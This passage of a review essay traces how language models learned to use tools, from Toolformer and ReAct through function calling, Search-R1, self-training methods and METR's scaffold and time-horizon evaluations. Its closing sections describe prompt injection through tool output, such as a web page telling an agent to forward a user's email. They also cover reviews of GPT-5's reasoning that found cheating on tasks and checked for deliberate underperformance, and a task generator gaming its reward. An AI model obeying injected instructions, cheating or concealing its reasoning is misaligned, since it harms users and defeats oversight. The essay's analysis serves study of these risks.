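The paper's subtitle, *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Use Tools*, is true of the filtering, where nobody marked a call as good or bad. But researchers chose the tools, wrote the demonstrations, set the thresholds for each tool and selected the texts. For the calculator, they kept documents that contained a phrase such as "equals" or "total of" before a number, or three nearby numbers of which one could be calculated from the other two. They also kept 1% of the documents that merely contained three numbers.

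Schick and colleagues also made Toolformer more likely to call tools when answering questions. Normally, a model would open a call only if the opening bracket were the most likely next token, but they let Toolformer open one whenever the bracket was among the ten most likely. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, Toolformer made calls in 8.5% of cases under the normal rule and scored 19.3%, barely better than the 18.9% it scored without tools. Under the top-ten rule, it made a call every time and scored 26.3%. On T-REx, the normal rule achieved about 70% of the top-ten rule's gain over using no tools.

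This weakens the claim that the model decides for itself when to use a tool. There was some evidence for it under the normal rule. On T-REx, the model made no call for about 60% of the statements and got 44.3% of those right, compared with 34.9% when it completed all the statements without tools. So it tended to skip the calls it needed least. With the top-ten rule, which produced the main results, it called a tool almost every time and was no longer selective.

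### One call and no second try

In the tests, Toolformer could make only one call per input, because otherwise it might have kept calling tools without ever answering. Unlike ReAct's model, it could not rephrase a failed search or look at further results.

Toolformer's training data also had no examples of one tool's output being used as another tool's input, because the calls were generated separately. Some questions require this, such as which club a footballer plays for now. A model could get the date from the calendar and then query Atlas for the player's club on that date. On a test made up of such questions, Toolformer used the calendar 0.2% of the time.

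Schick and colleagues list two more weaknesses. Small changes in the wording of a question could determine whether the model called a tool. The method also ignores how much computation each tool needs, so it treats a call to a large neural network the same as a call to a calculator.

### Whether tools beat a good prompt

The prompt in the arithmetic tests ended with "The answer is", so the model couldn't write out its steps before answering. This was fair to GPT-J, which is too small to benefit much from a chain of thought. But the tests don't show how much a calculator would help a larger model that can write out its steps.

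*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four larger models, including GPT-3.5 and the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. Its 342 experiments compared five ways of prompting a model to use tools against prompts without tools, on two sets of knowledge questions and two sets of arithmetic problems. All five had the same search engine and calculator. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, a prompt without tools had the best average score. Using tools also meant processing 5 to 10 times as many prompt tokens and generating 2 to 5 times as many.

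The tools did not help more on questions about obscure subjects or on problems with large numbers, where one would most expect them to. Jacovi and colleagues looked at 50 errors and found that the model caused about 60% of those with search and 80% of those with the calculator by giving the tool the wrong input.

They call current methods of tool use "a false promise", which seems too strong. The study tested Toolformer's style of call only through a prompt with a few examples, so it provides little evidence about a model trained to make such calls. The questions also came from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, and a search engine is most useful for facts that no model could have memorised. But the study shows that a tool-using model should have to beat the best available prompt without tools, and Toolformer was never tested against one. The finding about wrong inputs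 also supports training, because a model can learn to produce better inputs.

### Later attempts at self-training

The 2026 survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* treats Toolformer as the starting point for models that generate their own tool-use data, and describes a later shift towards checking the quality of that data.

Toolformer could use only the five tools in its training data. In *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024), a group that included three of Toolformer's creators, trained a model to choose among unfamiliar tools by reading their descriptions. They wrote descriptions of eight tools, had a Llama model invent more, and removed bad examples by hand, which left 173 imaginary tools. After training on 555 examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 picked the right tool from 17 real ones 94% of the time. This rose to 97% when the model also wrote and answered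 a question about the difference between its top two choices. It still needed three demonstrations of each tool to fill in the inputs.

Later experiments also show that a model can learn to call tools too often. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, described three tools to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had it answer questions, and trained it on its own correct answers. These are its scores on new questions:

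| Test | No tools | Tools, before training | Tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 31.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| TriviaQA | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 63.2 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| NQ-Open | 41.1 | 38.3 | 40.6 |

Self-training improved tool use on all four tests, but on two of them the model would still have done better without tools. Except on PopQA, the trained model called tools about half as often as before, so much of what it learned may have been when not to use them. When Luo and colleagues instead trained it only on answers that had used a tool, calls rose from 14.5% of questions to 67% in a preliminary test on TriviaQA, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%.

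Prompting could not get models that write long chains of thought to use a tool in the middle of their reasoning. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *START*, interrupted one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, after words such as "Wait" and inserted a suggestion to try Python. They kept problems that the model solved with this hint but not without it. Toolformer made a similar comparison, but looked for a lower loss instead of a correct answer. After two rounds of training on its own successes, the model went from 50.0% to 66.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The same kind of self-training without Python reached only 53.3%. That difference is just four problems out of 30, but the model trained with Python also did better on a set of 448 science questions, scoring 63.6% against 58.5%.

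By 2026 models were also writing the tasks. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning. The first copy generates a request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the second tries to produce that call. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second succeeds in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its attempts. This training raised the average score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 24.9% to 47.8% on five tests. The same model trained on existing datasets reached at most 46.1%.

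Acikgoz and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's own tasks can be better than human ones, but the evidence is thin. Tool-R0 beat all four datasets on only one of the five tests, Seal-Tools, and without that test its average would have been third. At least one of the "human" datasets, ToolACE, is largely synthetic, according to the survey. People also still specified the subjects, the number of tools and the rewards. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only 4.5 points, and the smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds. One explanation for such plateaus in long runs, mentioned in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), is that the problem generator learns to game its reward.

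Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, whose team includes Toolformer's Luke Zettlemoyer, had a model write whole practice environments as programs, with simulated tools, a database and several user requests. Part of the reward for writing an environment is

average score with a hint − average score without it

The difference SPADE uses resembles Toolformer's L⁻ − L⁺, since both measure how much a piece of extra information helps. SPADE uses it to find tasks that are difficult but possible, whereas Toolformer used it to find calls worth imitating. Training with SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and from 49.0% to 54.7% on a test of function calling over several turns. The tool-use experiments had no comparison model trained on a fixed set of environments, so they do not show how much the adaptive part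 of SPADE contributed.

SPADE's environments also start from human-written documents. In a version of the experiment with games instead of tools, Liu and colleagues measured the variety of the environments on a scale where 1 means they are all different. Variety was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. It was 0.70 when the model had the documents but no training in designing environments, so the variety came from the documents.

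## Function calling, agent frameworks and judging what an agent can do

ReAct's scaffold had to find a command such as `search[High Plains]` in ordinary text. This fails when the model words the command differently or puts a remark in front of it, and for this reason GPT-4o won no ALFWorld games in the study by Bhambri and colleagues. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that avoid much of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), these models were fine-tuned to recognise when a request needs an outside function and to reply with a call in a fixed format.

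### How function calling works

The developer first describes each function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that a piece of data must have and their types. The description of a weather function might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather in a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
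      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The developer's program sends this description to the model along with the user's question, for example about the weather in Boston. The model replies with the function's name and the arguments `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`. The program, not the model, runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then makes another call or writes an answer, and the loop ends when a reply contains no call.

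With function calling, developers no longer had to write exemplars, and the model could use functions it had never seen in training, which Toolformer could not. On the day of the release, Willison (2023) called the feature "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models fine-tuned to carry it out. That description fits ReAct's loop but leaves out its thoughts. In a podcast recorded soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, Yao said that function calling had no inner monologue by default, and he thought this mattered most for tools unlike those in the training data. Harrison Chase, who created the agent framework LangChain, recalled that OpenAI had recommended a workaround in which the developer adds a "thought" field before the real arguments, so the model has to fill it in first.

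### Influence and resemblance

ReAct influenced LangChain. Harrison Chase, LangChain's creator, saw the paper while looking for ideas for the framework and liked how simple and general it was. LangChain's first agent demonstration had a search tool and a calculator, and developers could add their own tools without changing the loop. By the time he discussed ReAct on a podcast, Chase thought few people still used the paper's specific prompts, and he was unsure whether to call the newer loops ReAct.

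There is less evidence that either paper shaped function calling. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither, but refers to the company's experience with ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI had also already fine-tuned a model to issue browser commands for WebGPT in 2021. Toolformer came out four months before function calling and also trained a model to write calls, but that similarity alone doesn't show that it influenced OpenAI.

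Toolformer has influenced how tool-use training data is made. In the textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling*, Lambert writes that most modern tool-use data is synthetic or bootstrapped, and gives "Toolformer-style self-labeling" as one way to make it.

AutoGPT was the most popular agent project of spring 2023. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into subtasks, prioritize them, store them in memory and carry them out. AutoGPT also had internet access.

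Newer agents leave more of this to the model. Reasoning models can run code in the middle of a chain of thought, and Lambert considers OpenAI's o3 a large advance in using tools over many steps. Some scaffolds also let the model write its calls as code. In one that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied, every action, including a web search, is a Python program that the model writes and runs. A program can pass one tool's output straight to another, which Toolformer never learned to do. Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how applications connect to tools, and its tool descriptions look much like the one above.

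### Search-R1: training the whole loop

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on whole trajectories, in which the model attempts a complete task and is rewarded at the end. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia.

The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, and to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer between different pairs of markers. It includes no example trajectory. When the model finishes a query, the scaffold pauses generation, retrieves three passages and inserts them. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the scaffold inserts a line telling it to rethink. The run ends when the model gives an answer or uses up its actions.

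The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with nothing for a good query or sensible reasoning. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the question, y the trajectory and r its reward. The second term discourages the model being trained, π, from drifting too far from a reference model, π₀. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, a second network estimates the reward to expect. Training makes the model's tokens more likely when a run turns out better than expected, and less likely when it turns out worse.

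A trajectory also contains passages from Wikipedia that the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues excluded these passages from the update so that training wouldn't treat them as the model's own choices. When they included the passages, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. Toolformer had trained on tool results along with the rest of the text.

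The study also shows how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from training. These are average scores for the 7-billion model that Qwen's developers had already tuned to follow instructions:

| | No search | One search, using the question | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 18.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 and 23.9 (two methods) |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.1 | – | 38.5 |

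Without training, the model did worse when it searched repeatedly than when the software searched for the question once. After training, repeated searching gave the best result. So the loop helped only a model that had learned to use it, at least at this size. The paper's headline gain of 41% comes from the version without instruction tuning, which reached 43.1%. The version in the table gained 27% over a single search.

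Like ReAct, Search-R1 alternates between reasoning, searches and results, pausing after each search. Like Toolformer, it learns from calls the model generates, without labels for individual calls. But its reward requires questions with known answers, as TALM's filter did, while Toolformer could learn from any web text. Jin and colleagues group Toolformer with methods that rely on high-quality labelled trajectories, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism. This is unfair, because Toolformer needed only 18 handwritten demonstrations. Its real disadvantage was that its training never included multi-step searches. *ReSearch* (2025), a parallel project, also used reinforcement learning to train models to search, without examples of reasoning to imitate.

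### Whether the scaffold or the model deserves the credit

Davidson and colleagues made an early case that tools and scaffolds add a great deal. They compared improvements using the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model that received the improvement, and C′ is the computation a model without it would need for the same score. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, and GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so they estimated Toolformer's gain on those tests at above 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement. For LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, they estimated a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but running the model this way took about 80 times the usual computation.

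These figures are hard to interpret for tools. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all. For example, GPT-3 could not have learned today's date from any amount of extra training. Toolformer is also hard to use as evidence for scaffolds, because its method changes the model.

Yao gives most of the credit to the model in a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*. In 2019, Yao had trained GPT-2 to play text games, but it took millions of steps to improve at one game and learned nothing that carried over to the next. Yao argues that it lacked the ability to think before acting. Adding endless possible thoughts to an agent's choices would normally make learning hopeless, like adding endless empty boxes to a choice between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. Yao says thinking works, as in ReAct, because pretraining has already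 taught the model which thoughts tend to help, but apologises for not being able to explain this fully.

Yao thinks the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may be the least important part once a model has broad pretraining and can reason as well as act. A method designed for one task might then improve performance on it by 5%, while the next general model improves it by 30%. These numbers are illustrative, and Yao's essay has no experiment that tests the ingredients separately. The essay still counts ReAct's idea of treating reasoning as an action as one of those ingredients.

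Measuring a scaffold's contribution requires removing or replacing one part of it while keeping the model, tasks and budget the same. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to this when it compared simple scaffolds with commercial ones on software tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop and in Anthropic's Claude Code, which has a much longer prompt, to-do lists and helper agents. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe, which generates several possible actions before each step and carries out the highest-rated one. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds.

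METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold would perform better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large advantage for elaborate scaffolds on tasks that an agent does alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, in which a person checks and corrects the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user. The 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent real-world improvement came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it by testing every model in Inspect, which the post describes as a proprietary harness. A METR researcher replied that the organisation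 had tested both products. Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and it can run many different scaffolds.

Scaffolds seem to affect token use more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

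In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences in accuracy on questions that require browsing and reading files. With Claude Opus 4.7, ReAct trailed scaffolds that had a separate planning stage by up to 28 points. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, which mostly hit the planning scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had a different web tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Starace ran the models with their built-in reasoning off, which may have made an external planner more useful than usual. With GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the same questions was only 6 points.

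Gundlach and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard with 18 models and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than models did. This result depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. In some cases, a scaffold designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost, though they warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They also found that a scaffold that improves one model's performance can worsen another's, so the relative contributions of model and scaffold vary between agents.

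The reverse experiment changes the model and keeps the task the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes models, working with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

### From AutoGPT to late 2026

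The agents of 2023 failed at fairly simple tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe a test in which four agents from that year could generally find a password in a file system but could not create a Bitcoin wallet. AutoGPT, which may not have been one of the four, did much worse than a specialised agent at learning skills in the video game Minecraft.

ReAct's tests no longer distinguish strong agents well, since GPT-4o was already winning over 90% of ALFWorld games in 2025. METR instead measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works.

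*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5, which METR measured in its ReAct loop. That supports Yao's side of the dispute, since the loop does little more than have the model act, read the result and repeat. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its original set has too few tasks that long.

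METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Agents kept improving quickly on tasks where software can check the result, but did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

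Results from real work are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam derives from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data. The exact ratio is doubtful because it relies on converting scores from another capability index into METR's task lengths. But METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones, so a large gap is plausible. Even allowing for such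 a gap, these agents are far more capable than those of 2023.

### Hostile instructions in tool output

An agent reads a tool's output in the same context as its user's instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's email, the model may follow it. Willison calls this prompt injection. OpenAI warned about it in the function-calling announcement, citing a working demonstration. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something.

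When ReAct searched Wikipedia, the worst outcome was a wrong answer. The risk is much greater for an agent that can read any website and also send messages. OpenAI's advice is sensible but conflicts with the purpose of such an agent. An agent meant to search the web can't restrict itself to trusted pages, and it saves little time if a person has to approve every step.

### Reading an agent's thoughts

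ReAct also let a person supervise an agent by reading its thoughts, spotting mistakes and correcting them. Reading a model's reasoning has since proved useful in practice. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating on tasks. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose. METR later based part of its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on that model's reasoning.

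When reviewers find a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning, it is strong evidence of cheating, since a model is unlikely to make up such a plan. But they can't learn from it how often a model cheats without writing about it. The tampering experiments of 2026 also gave mixed results. The robot controller did just as well with the opposite advice, so reading its reasoning would have explained little about why the robot moved as it did.

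Reinforcement learning could make this worse. Search-R1's reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward even if the reasoning before it is misleading. The penalty for drifting from the reference model may help keep the text readable, but it does not depend on whether the text is true.
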